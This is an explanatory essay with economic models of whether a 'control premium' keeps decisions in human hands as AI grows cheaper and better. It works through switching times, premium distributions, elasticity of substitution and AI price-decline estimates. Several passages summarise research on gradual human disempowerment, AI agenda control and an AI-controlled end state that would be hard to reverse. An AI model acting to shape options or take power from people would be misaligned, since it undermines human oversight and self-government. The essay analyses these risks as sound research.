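# Can a preference for human decision-making survive a growing AI cost advantage?

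## What a control premium is and what it is meant to protect

A control premium is what a person, a firm or a government gives up, in money or in results, to keep a decision in human hands. In this sense the phrase comes from experimental economics. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and found that people gave up part of their expected earnings in order to bet on themselves. (Corporate finance uses the same phrase for the extra that a buyer pays for a controlling stake in a company, which is a different matter.)

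Replacing the human partner with an AI raises a new difficulty, because AI systems keep getting cheaper and better and human partners mostly do not. If people will pay only a limited extra amount for a human, and the gap in price or quality keeps widening, eventually hardly anyone may pay it. A delegation model, a formal model in which people, firms or states choose whether a human or an AI makes a decision, can be used to work out when that would happen.

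Suppose Ana is about to retire with $100,000 in savings and must decide how to invest it and how fast to spend it. A human financial adviser or an AI can make the plan. The AI is cheap, and AI advice also reaches people who can't find or afford a professional. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) weighs this benefit against a longer list of risks. If the two plans are equally good and the adviser charges more, Ana's control premium is the largest price difference she would accept and still go to the adviser. If the fees are equal and the AI's plan is better, her premium is the most she would give up in results to use the adviser.

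A client who pays more for a human adviser because she expects better work is not paying a control premium. Owens and colleagues had to make a similar distinction, since a participant who bets on herself may do so because she thinks she knows the answer. They elicited participants' beliefs separately, then compared the actual bets with those that someone with the same beliefs would have placed if interested only in money.

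### What people may be paying for

Someone who says she wants a human in charge may want to decide for herself, to have a human decide about her, or to buy something a human made. People often have these wishes together, but an AI threatens each differently.

The evidence that people value deciding for themselves is the most direct. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for separating the value of holding a decision right from the value of what the holder gets by using it, and the large majority of their subjects valued the right itself. The quiz experiment concerned the same wish, but the alternative to control was another person, not an AI. If Ana only wants to make her own choices, she has no reason to prefer the adviser to the AI, because either one would draw up the plan for her. An AI that lays out the options and waits for her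 to choose might suit her better than an adviser who takes over.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, using 45 everyday and work scenarios. Respondents distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how much it should lead, and who should have final authority. Many were content for the AI to do much of the work as long as a human kept oversight, approval or the last word. Those who expected to save money leaned further towards automation, and those who worried about losing personal fulfilment leaned away from it. Respondents didn't have to pay for the control they chose, so their answers show what kind of control people want but very little about how much they would pay for it.

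A defendant before a judge, or a patient whose doctor chooses the treatment, isn't making the decision but may value having a human make it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this matters for more than comfort because officials apply rigid laws with human discretion, and soldiers and police officers can question or refuse orders. It also warns that a legal system in which AIs draft, interpret and apply the law could become too complex for people to deal with directly. The defendant neither chooses nor pays her judge, so the state bears the cost of keeping judges human, and the person who most wants a human judge has little say over how much is spent. A doctor may be paid by the patient, an insurer or a government.

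For some goods and services, a human provider is part of what the buyer wants. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls these human-intrinsic. A concert, for example, needs human performers even once robots can play as well. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas uses "relational sector" for much the same thing and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craftwork in it.

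Models of the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, mostly concern this last wish. In the standard models of automation, the labour share falls towards zero once machines can do everything, and human-intrinsic goods are a main candidate for an exception. Forethought's essay concludes that these goods will probably slow the fall without reversing it, while Imas expects labour to keep a substantial share. Neither conclusion tells us whether people or AIs will make the decisions. People could spend half their income on live music while AIs made every investment, sentenced every defendant and wrote every budget, and the labour share would still be substantial. A few thousand people could also hold every important office on modest salaries while the labour share was close to zero. The wish for human company and the wish for human control overlap in jobs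 like that of Ana's adviser, whose judgment and company she may be paying for together. Wages also affect control indirectly, which is why Forethought's essay considers the labour share. If almost all income goes to owners of capital, influence over the future is likely to concentrate among them.

### Putting a number on the premium

Suppose an AI charges Ana $200 for a retirement plan, and she would pay an equally good human adviser up to $250. There are three ways to express this preference.

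Her control premium, π, is 25 percent, so she chooses the human as long as he costs no more than 1+π, or 1.25, times as much as the AI.

As a sacrifice share, written φ, it is the largest fraction of the AI's result that she would forgo to keep control. Let both charge $200, and let the AI's plan bring in $1,000 a year. An adviser whose plan brings in $800 costs 1.25 times as much per dollar of income, which is exactly her limit, so φ is 20 percent. In general

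1 + π = 1 / (1 − φ).

The sacrifice share and the percentage premium are close when both are small, but the premium soon grows much faster. Owens and colleagues reported that the average participant sacrificed 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings, which corresponds to a premium of roughly 9 to 18 percent. Giving up half the result means accepting a price twice as high, and giving up nine tenths means accepting one ten times as high.

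As a fixed-sum premium it is $50, an amount that does not depend on what the AI charges.

At an AI price of $200, all three describe the same woman. If the price drops to $20, she will pay the adviser at most $25 with a 25 percent premium and at most $70 with a fixed premium of $50. Neither amount covers the $240 he needs for his time. A fixed premium larger than his whole fee would keep him in business even if the AI were free, but a percentage premium would then be zero.

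The premium is compared with the advantage ratio, R, which is the human's cost per unit of result divided by the AI's. Ana picks the human while R is at most 1+π. The pessimistic argument assumes that R grows at some rate g, so it must eventually exceed a ceiling that stays at 1.25. Modelers also naturally start by writing the desire for control as a ratio. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a formal study of when a person should hand decisions to an algorithm, suggests an extension that represents this desire as a factor between the human's average loss and the machine's, which is a percentage premium with errors in place of prices. This form is convenient, but the experiments don't require it.

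### Counting the human share

The human share is the part of decision-making that stays with humans. It can be measured by the number of decisions humans make, the spending that goes to human deciders, the stakes that ride on human decisions, or the wealth of the people who choose humans. For example, a market might have two clients: Ben, who refuses to use an AI and pays a human adviser to invest his pension, and Carla, who lets an AI manage her affairs.

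| In one year | Ben (human adviser) | Carla (AI) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Spending on fees | $300 | $190 | 61% |
| Stakes | $100,000 | $190,000 | 34% |
| Wealth of the chooser | $200,000 | $9,800,000 | 2% |

This market is mostly human or almost wholly automated, depending on which row of the table you use. If Ben and Carla swapped fortunes, the last figure would rise to 98 percent and the other three would not change. Spending is the easiest of the four to misread, because human advisers cost more than the AI and so can receive most of the money while making hardly any of the decisions.

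Kulveit and colleagues propose similar indicators: the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.

Any such count depends on what qualifies as a human decision. If Ben's adviser asks an AI for three portfolios and approves one, it is unclear who decided. Since Aghion and Tirole (1997), economists have distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that propose the options, where managers can keep the formal sign-off while real authority moves to the system. A worse case is what Elish named a moral crumple zone, a human who has no meaningful control and is there only to absorb the liability.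 *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends designing against this, and adds that overseers who receive too many approval requests may start approving by habit. Counting signatures therefore gives only an upper bound on the share of decisions humans make, and the true share may be much lower. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests better indicators, including how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide.

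### Why the human share might matter

Kulveit and colleagues give the most developed account of what could be lost even if Carla is happy with her AI and her money grows. They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people have had more influence implicitly, because these systems have never been able to run without human work and thinking. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to educate them. A government that needs human soldiers cannot do too much harm to the population they come from. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

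If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people to do it, and on this account they lose much of their reason to serve human interests. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. The problem also spreads, since firms that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition displaces those who resist replacing people, a claim that needs separate examination.

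A control premium, such as the extra amount a consumer chooses to pay for a human adviser, is one of the deliberate mechanisms for keeping people involved in decisions. Their involvement used to require no premium because the work could not be done without them. Once AI can do the work, enough consumers would have to choose to pay extra to preserve that involvement.

A control premium could be meant to protect against either of two losses. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep substantial wealth, and may even grow richer, but have less and less part in economic and political decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them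 for land and energy. Carla's market, at 5 percent of decisions, illustrates relative disempowerment, since nobody in it is poor. The argument that this condition is dangerous rests on imperfect historical analogies, such as rentier states, which still needed human officials and police. Kulveit and colleagues note that nobody has ever seen a society in which people lacked implicit influence.

They also ask for ways to measure the loss, and Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer one that doesn't use prices. Their model, published by RAND, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach collective decisions. It is built on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose three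 metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a committee of five people runs Ana's pension fund by majority vote. Any three members can settle a matter and no two can, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them entirely human. If AIs take two of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human. If an AI takes a third seat, the number and size of the coalitions still don't change, but the three AIs can outvote the two remaining humans on everything.

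Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways humans lose agency. Disenfranchisement removes people from decision-making roles, and AI enfranchisement gives AIs decision-making power of their own. Both happened to the pension committee at once. In agenda control, the AI has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who vote. For example, five humans could still sit on the committee but choose among three funds that an AI had picked from thousands. The loss of agency wouldn't be visible in a list of members. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people don't know about the options they never see.

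In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This condition describes concentration of power, so a small human junta would also meet it. The composition metric is needed to tell whether humans or AIs are in the coalition. Boudreaux argues that an end state with AIs in control would be hard to leave because the AIs would have to decide to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AIs from so many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

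Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track the composition of these coalitions over time and to test whether they could still restore human decision-making. With a required minimum, the committee would have to keep its humans even if the AI were a thousand times better, whereas Ana, with her 25 percent premium, would switch to the AI once the adviser cost more than 1.25 times as much.

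## Why a fixed percentage premium loses to a growing advantage

Ana's 25 percent premium is modest, but the argument that a percentage premium only delays the switch to AI applies to premiums of any size. The argument has four premises.

1. Human and AI provision are interchangeable apart from the premium. Either can do the whole job, and the buyer gives the job to whichever is better value after allowing for her preference.
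2. The premium is a fixed percentage, the same for every buyer and in every year.
3. The advantage ratio R grows without limit.
4. The human's price does not fall.

Buyers can still prefer human decisions even when human and AI decisions are interchangeable. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work after full automation, calls such tastes "preference limits" and lists them among three limits on automation. Under the premises above, though, the preference only adds a fixed markup, so one human decision is always worth 1+π AI decisions to the buyer.

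The premise about R already includes the premise about the human's price. The latter is stated separately because AI progress alone does not make R grow. If an adviser halved his fee every time the AI's price halved, R would stay the same. Whether human wages would adjust like that, and whether AI can keep getting cheaper forever, are separate questions.

### The switching time

Let R0 be the ratio today and let R grow at rate g, so that after t years

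R(t) = R0 · e^(gt).

Setting R(t) equal to the buyer's limit, 1+π, and solving for t gives the moment she switches:

t* = ln((1 + π) / R0) / g.

Ana's adviser charges $240 and the AI costs $200, so R0 is 1.2, and her limit is 1.25. If the AI's price halves every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and t* is about 0.06 years. She leaves her adviser after about three weeks, when the AI's price reaches $192.

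Ana started close to her limit. A larger premium would have given her more time, but not proportionally more, because R grows exponentially. If she doubles the most she is willing to pay, she can keep choosing the human until R doubles once more, which takes the same time whether R goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. The table starts from equal costs (R0 = 1) and measures time in halvings of the AI's cost relative to the human's.

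| Most the buyer will pay | Sacrifice share φ | Halvings until she switches | If a halving takes 1 year | If a halving takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times the AI's price | 13% | 0.2 | 2.4 months | 1 year |
| 2 times | 50% | 1 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 10 times | 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 10 | 10 years | 50 years |

Someone who would pay a thousand times the AI's price for a human decision will keep choosing humans only three times as long as someone who would pay ten times the AI's price. The growth rate of the AI's cost advantage, g, matters more, since doubling it halves every duration in the table.

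Some firms seem to have passed several of these thresholds already. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used records from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works, to follow firms that hired freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. He compared firms that had relied heavily on these marketplaces with firms that had relied on them little. He estimated that for every dollar that left the marketplaces, AI spending rose by 3 cents at the firms that had relied on them most and by 30 cents at a middle group.

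If the AI did the same work, those figures give an R of about 33 and 3.3. (Stevens puts the larger saving at 20 to 25 times.) A buyer who would pay up to twice the AI's price for a human would switch to the AI at either ratio, while one who would pay up to ten times the price would switch only at 33.

These estimates of R are rough. Stevens could not see what firms spent on engineers and infrastructure to make the AI useful, or tell from spending records whether its work was as good as the freelancers'. The most exposed firms spent unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, so some of the later fall in that spending may have been a return to normal. Firms presumably also began with the work where AI was cheapest, so we can infer little from their spending about R for a pension plan or a court verdict.

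Still, more than half of the firms that paid for marketplace freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. All-or-nothing switching would produce this pattern, although some of those firms may have stopped needing freelancers.

### When premia differ from person to person

Everyone in the table switches on the same date because everyone has the same premium. Suppose instead that many people each hand over one decision per year, and each has her own limit, 1+π. The human share by number of decisions is then the fraction of people whose limit is at least R.

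How quickly this fraction shrinks depends on how many people have very large premia. One common way to describe a population with a long tail of extreme cases is a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of people with a limit above R is

R^(−α).

The exponent α sets how thick the tail is. With α = 1, half the population would pay more than twice the AI's price, one in ten would pay more than ten times, and one in a thousand would pay more than a thousand times. The share who would pay more than ten times falls to one in a hundred with α = 2 and rises to nearly a third with α = 0.5.

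The human share of decisions, by number, still goes to zero, though there is no longer a single switching date. Since R grows at rate g, the share falls at rate αg, so it shrinks by the same fraction every year.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies the same mathematics to tasks instead of people. In its model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If complexity has a Pareto tail, some tasks always remain for humans, but the fraction that remains shrinks at a constant rate.

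Spending can behave quite differently. Set the AI's price at 1, so that a human costs R. A fraction R^(−α) of people pay R each, and the rest pay 1 each:

human spending = R · R^(−α) = R^(1−α)

AI spending = 1 − R^(−α), which approaches 1 as R grows

human share of spending = R^(1−α) / (R^(1−α) + 1 − R^(−α)).

The human share of spending tends to 1 if α is below 1 and to 0 if α is above 1. If α equals 1, human spending stays at 1 while AI spending approaches 1, so the share tends to one half.

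Consider a million clients when an adviser costs $240 and the AI costs 24 cents, so that R is 1,000.

| α | Clients who keep a human | Paid to humans | Paid to the AI | Human share of decisions | Human share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31,623 | $7.6 million | $0.2 million | 3.2% | 97% |
| 1 | 1,000 | $240,000 | $239,760 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | $240 | $240,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

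At cost parity, these clients paid human advisers $240 million, and now they pay them $7.6 million. Human advisers receive 97 percent of the money only because the other 968,000 clients pay almost nothing.

The boundary at α = 1 is also where the population's average limit becomes infinite. Everyone who still chooses a human at ratio R has a limit of at least R. Human spending per head of population is R times the fraction of people still choosing humans, so it can't exceed those people's contribution to the average limit. If that average is finite, their contribution approaches zero as R grows, and so does the human share of spending. This holds for any distribution of fixed premia, Pareto or not.

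Korinek and Suh similarly find that labour's share of income can differ from its share of tasks. When machines take over tasks faster than the economy can accumulate capital, wages collapse and labour's share of income falls to zero. At an intermediate pace of automation, labour's share of income tends to one even as the fraction of tasks people do shrinks towards zero, because the remaining human work is so scarce.

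Human deciders disappear much sooner if the distribution of premia has a thin tail. Suppose premia average 100 percent and the fraction of people with a premium above x is e^(−x). At R = 10, about one person in 8,000 still chooses a human. Among eight billion people, the last one switches at an R of around 24, less than five halvings after parity. If nobody accepts an R above ten, the human share reaches zero after 3.3 halvings.

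If 1 percent of people always choose a human, however large the AI cost advantage grows, the human share of decisions never falls below 1 percent. That group's share of spending on decisions is 91 percent when a human decision costs 1,000 times as much as an AI one (R = 1,000), and it approaches 100 percent as R increases.

But this assumes that each person needs a fixed number of decisions, and people may instead have a fixed budget. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) analyzes how the choices of people with fixed budgets and different tastes add up. In this framework, someone who sees two goods as perfect substitutes spends her whole budget on whichever is better value. People who care about only one good spend everything on it at any price, so their share of total spending never changes.

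Applying this to human decisions reverses the result. If people who accept only human deciders hold 1 percent of all budgets, they account for 1 percent of spending and buy the same number of human decisions however cheap AI becomes. But if everyone else uses cheaper AI to buy a thousand times as many decisions as at parity, the human share of decisions falls from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent. The share of decisions a committed minority preserves therefore depends on whether cheap AI leads other people to have many more decisions made.

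### When a human and an AI do different work

So far we have assumed that each decision goes entirely to a human or entirely to an AI. But Ana might want the AI to run the projections and the adviser to talk her out of selling everything in a crash. She would then buy some of each, and the mix would change as R rose.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly. When human provision becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI provision, the ratio of human to AI quantities falls by about σ percent. The usual model, known as constant elasticity of substitution, keeps σ the same at every price. If the buyer also gives both kinds of provision equal weight, then

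human quantity / AI quantity = R^(−σ).

Each human unit costs R times as much as an AI unit, so multiplying by R gives the ratio of spending:

human spending / AI spending = R^(1−σ).

At R = 1,000 the shares are as follows.

| σ | Human share of quantity | Human share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0, the buyer uses human and AI work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and humans keep half of the work forever. If σ is above 0, the human share of quantity goes to zero as AI's cost advantage grows, but the human share of spending goes to zero only if σ is above 1.

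The figures for σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 almost exactly match those for Pareto tails with α = 0.5, 1 and 2. When many people each choose one option or the other, their total demand can look like that of a single buyer who mixes the two. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) credits Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1989) with deriving constant-elasticity demand from such a population.

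Sandomirskiy and Ushchev add that, for two goods, people with fixed budgets who each see the goods as perfect substitutes can together generate any market demand in which the goods are substitutes. They can't generate demand with σ below 1, which requires people to keep buying the same number of decisions as prices change, as the million clients did. Market-wide sales figures therefore can't show whether individual buyers want a mix or whether some are committed to humans and others are not.

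In this model, a percentage premium π divides R by 1+π, so relative spending is (R/(1+π))^(1−σ). If σ is 2 and the buyer values a human unit at ten times an AI unit, so 1+π = 10, humans get 1 percent of spending at R = 1,000, the same share they would get at R = 100 without the premium. The premium therefore delays the decline in their share by 3.3 halvings, as in the switching table. As σ grows towards infinity, the mix becomes an abrupt switch at R = 1+π.

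The outcome depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. In the growth model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income if and only if σ is above 1. *Don't write off human labor yet*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that σ will settle who is right about the future of human labour. σ is also the pivotal parameter in the model of *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), but that paper notes that existing estimates of σ are for traditional capital, not AI. They may not carry over to a technology that can make decisions as well as do physical work.

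One argument for a σ below 1 concerns what AI can learn. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, distinguishes between skill that a system can learn from text and other records and "first-personal" skill, which comes from living through situations, such as a teacher's sense that a student has shut down. If a task needs both and the σ between them is below 1, a worker who lacks either one produces nothing. Wong assumes that AI has no first-personal skill, so an AI working alone would fail at such tasks however cheap computing becomes, and they would permanently stay with humans.

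His opening example is IKEA, where a chatbot came to resolve about 47 percent of customer inquiries and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. The example fits his account, but it doesn't show that humans will keep doing the design work.

Wong's conclusion holds only if AI has no first-personal skill at all. An AI with even a little could produce some output, and cheaper computing would presumably make that output very cheap. As evidence, Wong cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than unaided colleagues to get the right answer on a task that combined an executive interview with company data. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result can't establish a permanent limit. Also, Wong's protected tasks are ones AI can't do, so a client who hires a human for them isn't paying a control premium.

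Forethought's essay on human-intrinsic goods describes a way for tastes to produce a similar effect. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-made goods L is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

She could live happily on machine goods alone, since they can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human goods at most 1. But she can get enough of machine goods. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices are proportional to the value she places on one more unit of each good. Human goods then take 9 percent of her spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. When K is 10, another machine-made gadget is worth almost nothing to her, while another concert is worth as much as it was when K was 1.

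According to the essay, this probably wouldn't last, because inventors have a reason to make something new when consumers are satiated. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though its maker controls the supply and many people are attached to the original. If AI can keep inventing goods and services, a σ measured over today's products probably understates how far people will move away from human ones in the long run. In decision-making, AI could offer new forms of advice that replace things people now think they can get only from a person.

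### Which premises carry the result

If people differ, or can mix human and AI work, the human share of decisions falls at a different rate, and the human share of spending can stay high. In these models, the share of decisions still falls to zero unless some group never switches or buyers use humans and AIs in fixed proportions. That result also depends on R growing without limit and the premium staying a fixed percentage. If R stopped at 10, for example, a population with α = 1 would still leave 10 percent of its decisions to humans.

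Alternatively, premiums could grow. To keep a human indefinitely, a buyer needs a limit, 1+π, that grows at least as fast as R. Ana now accepts up to 1.25 times the AI's price. If the AI's relative cost halves every year, she would have to accept 2.5 times the AI's price in a year and 1,280 times in ten years.

Paying 1,280 times the AI's price is less absurd than it sounds if R grows only because the AI gets cheaper. After ten halvings from $192, the AI charges about 19 cents, and 1,280 times that is $240, the adviser's usual price. The fixed percentage now seems like the stranger assumption. It implies that a woman who would once have paid $50 extra for a human adviser will now pay no more than 5 cents extra, though a falling AI price gives her no obvious reason to care a thousand times less.

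Now suppose that R grows because the AI's results get better. Both charge $200, and the adviser's plan still brings in $800 a year. At R = 1,280 the AI's plan brings in $1,024,000, so staying with the adviser costs Ana over a million dollars a year. Her fixed sacrifice share of 20 percent would let her give up $204,800, far more than the $200 a year she would forgo today, but she would have to sacrifice 99.9 percent to keep the adviser.

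Korinek and Suh simulate a version of this choice for a whole economy, in which a government holds back automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost 100 percent of what it could have produced.

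## Which advantages of AI grow without limit

The economy in Korinek and Suh's simulation forgoes almost everything because the output it could have had keeps growing. A falling AI price can't have that effect by itself. Suppose an insurer pays a human $50 to review a claim, and an AI does the job equally well for $5. The human costs ten times as much, and choosing him costs the insurer an extra $45. If the AI's price falls to 5 cents, he costs a thousand times as much, but the extra cost is still only $49.95. If c is the human's price, then

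extra cost = c · (1 − 1/R),

which approaches c as R grows and never exceeds it.

An insurer willing to pay a fixed premium of more than $50 for a human reviewer would therefore always keep one. A premium set as a percentage of the AI's price, however large, would eventually fail to cover the extra cost of the human as the AI got cheaper, even though that extra cost can rise by at most another 5 cents.

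Nine tenths of the extra cost has already been reached when R is 10, so an insurer that still prefers the human at that point is unlikely to change its mind over the last $5. But that is the cost per claim, and an insurer with a million claims a year would pay almost $50 million extra a year to keep humans on all of them. These figures also assume that the human's fee stays at $50.

### How fast the price is falling

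With a percentage premium, the speed of the price decline determines when the switch happens, and recent estimates of that speed vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of matching an earlier model's benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40 a year. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, and Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

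Prices per token (the chunk of text by which AI companies charge) can mislead, because newer models often "think" before answering and so use many more tokens on the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by multiplying prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. On the science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The researchers attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stiffer competition.

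In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual decline. Two estimates that use posted prices across much more of the market show slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. In *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), a capability-adjusted price index for text and code models fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 percent interval: about 10 to 59 percent).

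| Estimate | What it follows | Price divides each year by | R doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to March 2025 | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | 9 to 900 | 1 to 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of AI at a fixed level of performance | 13 | 3 months |
| Du | Token prices by market tier | 1.6 to 1.9 | 13 to 19 months |
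| Zhu | Posted token prices, adjusted for capability | 1.7 | 16 months |

The last column assumes that the human's price stays the same. If the human and the AI start at the same price, the switching-time formula implies that a buyer who would pay up to ten times the AI's price for a human switches to the AI after 11 months at Epoch AI's newer rate and after four and a half years at Zhu's.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The first three estimates track the lowest price at a given level of capability, as a bargain-hunting buyer would. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on the market, whose average price rose slightly. The index fell only because new models were more capable at about the same price. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

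Someone choosing between a human and an AI cares about the cost of a finished task, and Zhu's evidence on that is much weaker. His three series change by 0.31, 0.79 and −0.48 a year in logarithms, and all are compatible with no change. These results aren't strong evidence against Epoch AI's figure, because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months, and his data include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier that Epoch AI's researchers used.

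None of these estimates compares AI with humans. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer by asking how long a task AI can complete at least half the time while staying within a set fraction of what a human would cost. At limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost, the task length doubled about every three months. So the range of tasks on which R exceeds 32 seems to be growing quickly, at least among tasks that researchers can set and mark.

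People don't always buy the cheapest adequate AI, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest, most capable models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, so they may not get cheaper even when tokens do. If Ana insisted on the best model, her bill might rise every year. The AI's advantage over her adviser would then have to come from a better plan.

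### When the results keep improving

A better plan threatens the preference for a human in a different way, because no equivalent of the $50 limit applies. If Ana stays with her $800-a-year adviser when a plan from an AI at the same price would earn her R times as much, her loss grows as R rises.

| R | Extra cost of the $50 human review | Income Ana forgoes each year with her adviser | Share forgone |
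|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $45.00 | $7,200 | 90% |
| 100 | $49.50 | $79,200 | 99% |
| 1,000 | $49.95 | $799,200 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | $50.00 | about $800 million | 99.9999% |

The share is 1 − 1/R in both cases, which is why a model written entirely in ratios treats them as the same problem.

If the AI's result keeps doubling, its advantage will eventually exceed any fixed sum a person is willing to forgo, just as it will exceed any fixed percentage. Someone willing to forgo $10,000 a year would leave the adviser when R passed 13.5, less than four doublings from parity. Someone willing to forgo $100,000 a year would stay for about seven doublings.

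AI advice will not make a $100,000 retirement fund produce $800 million a year. The gains from investment advice are probably limited, since clients who all use the same excellent AI can't all beat the market. Open-ended gains are more plausible in research, engineering and running companies, where a good decision increases what later decisions can affect. An organisation that keeps humans in charge of such work may face a loss that keeps growing, however rich it was at the start.

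### Decisions with a ceiling

Many decisions can't be improved without end, because the best possible answer is simply the right one. An insurance claim is valid or it isn't, and an X-ray shows a fracture or doesn't. If a human is right 95 percent of the time and a mistake loses the whole stake, a perfect AI gains 5 percent of the stake on average, and no later AI can gain more. In general, for a human accuracy a and a stake S,

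largest possible gain from the AI = (1 − a) · S.

On claims worth $1,000, a perfect AI saves the insurer $50 per claim in avoided mistakes. If it is also free, the insurer saves the reviewer's $50 fee. An insurer willing to pay a fixed sum of just over $100 extra per claim for human review would keep the human reviewer permanently, even if the AI were perfect and free.

Leaving fees aside, a sacrifice share of 5 percent is enough. Ana's 20 percent would be enough for a human who was right only 80 percent of the time. Unlike a fixed sum, a sacrifice share also grows with the stakes, so the same 5 percent comes to $50 million on a billion-dollar merger.

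This protection disappears if people compare the ratio of mistakes instead of the difference in losses. When the AI's error rate drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the human goes from making 5 times as many mistakes as the AI to making 500 times as many, while the insurer's loss from keeping him rises only from 4 to 4.99 percent of the stake. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* suggests writing the control premium as a factor between the human's average loss and the AI's. Such a premium would eventually fail to justify keeping the human, because any fixed multiple of the AI's loss approaches zero as that loss does.

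A small loss to the buyer can also be a large one to somebody else. If a hospital keeps a doctor who misses one diagnosis in twenty when an AI would miss none, the patients whose diagnoses are missed bear nearly all of the harm. Some decisions have no ceiling of this kind because people disagree about the right answer. For example, they disagree about how long a prison sentence should be, so a claim that an AI gives better sentences first needs a standard of comparison.

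AI still has room to improve on much ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### A fixed cost on delegation

The 5 percent figure assumes that the human goes on being right 95 percent of the time. Someone who leaves most decisions to an AI may get worse at making them. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled this with two quantities that change together: a person's skill θ, between 0 and 1, and the fraction p of tasks she hands to the AI. Her average loss when she works alone is (1 − θ)², and the AI's is (1 − θa)², where θa is its skill. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

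dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The first term in the skill equation is practice, which raises skill on the tasks she does herself. The second is decay on the tasks she hands over, at a speed set by Δ. In the delegation equation, she relies more on the AI when it does better than she does and less when it does worse, and κ sets how fast she adjusts.

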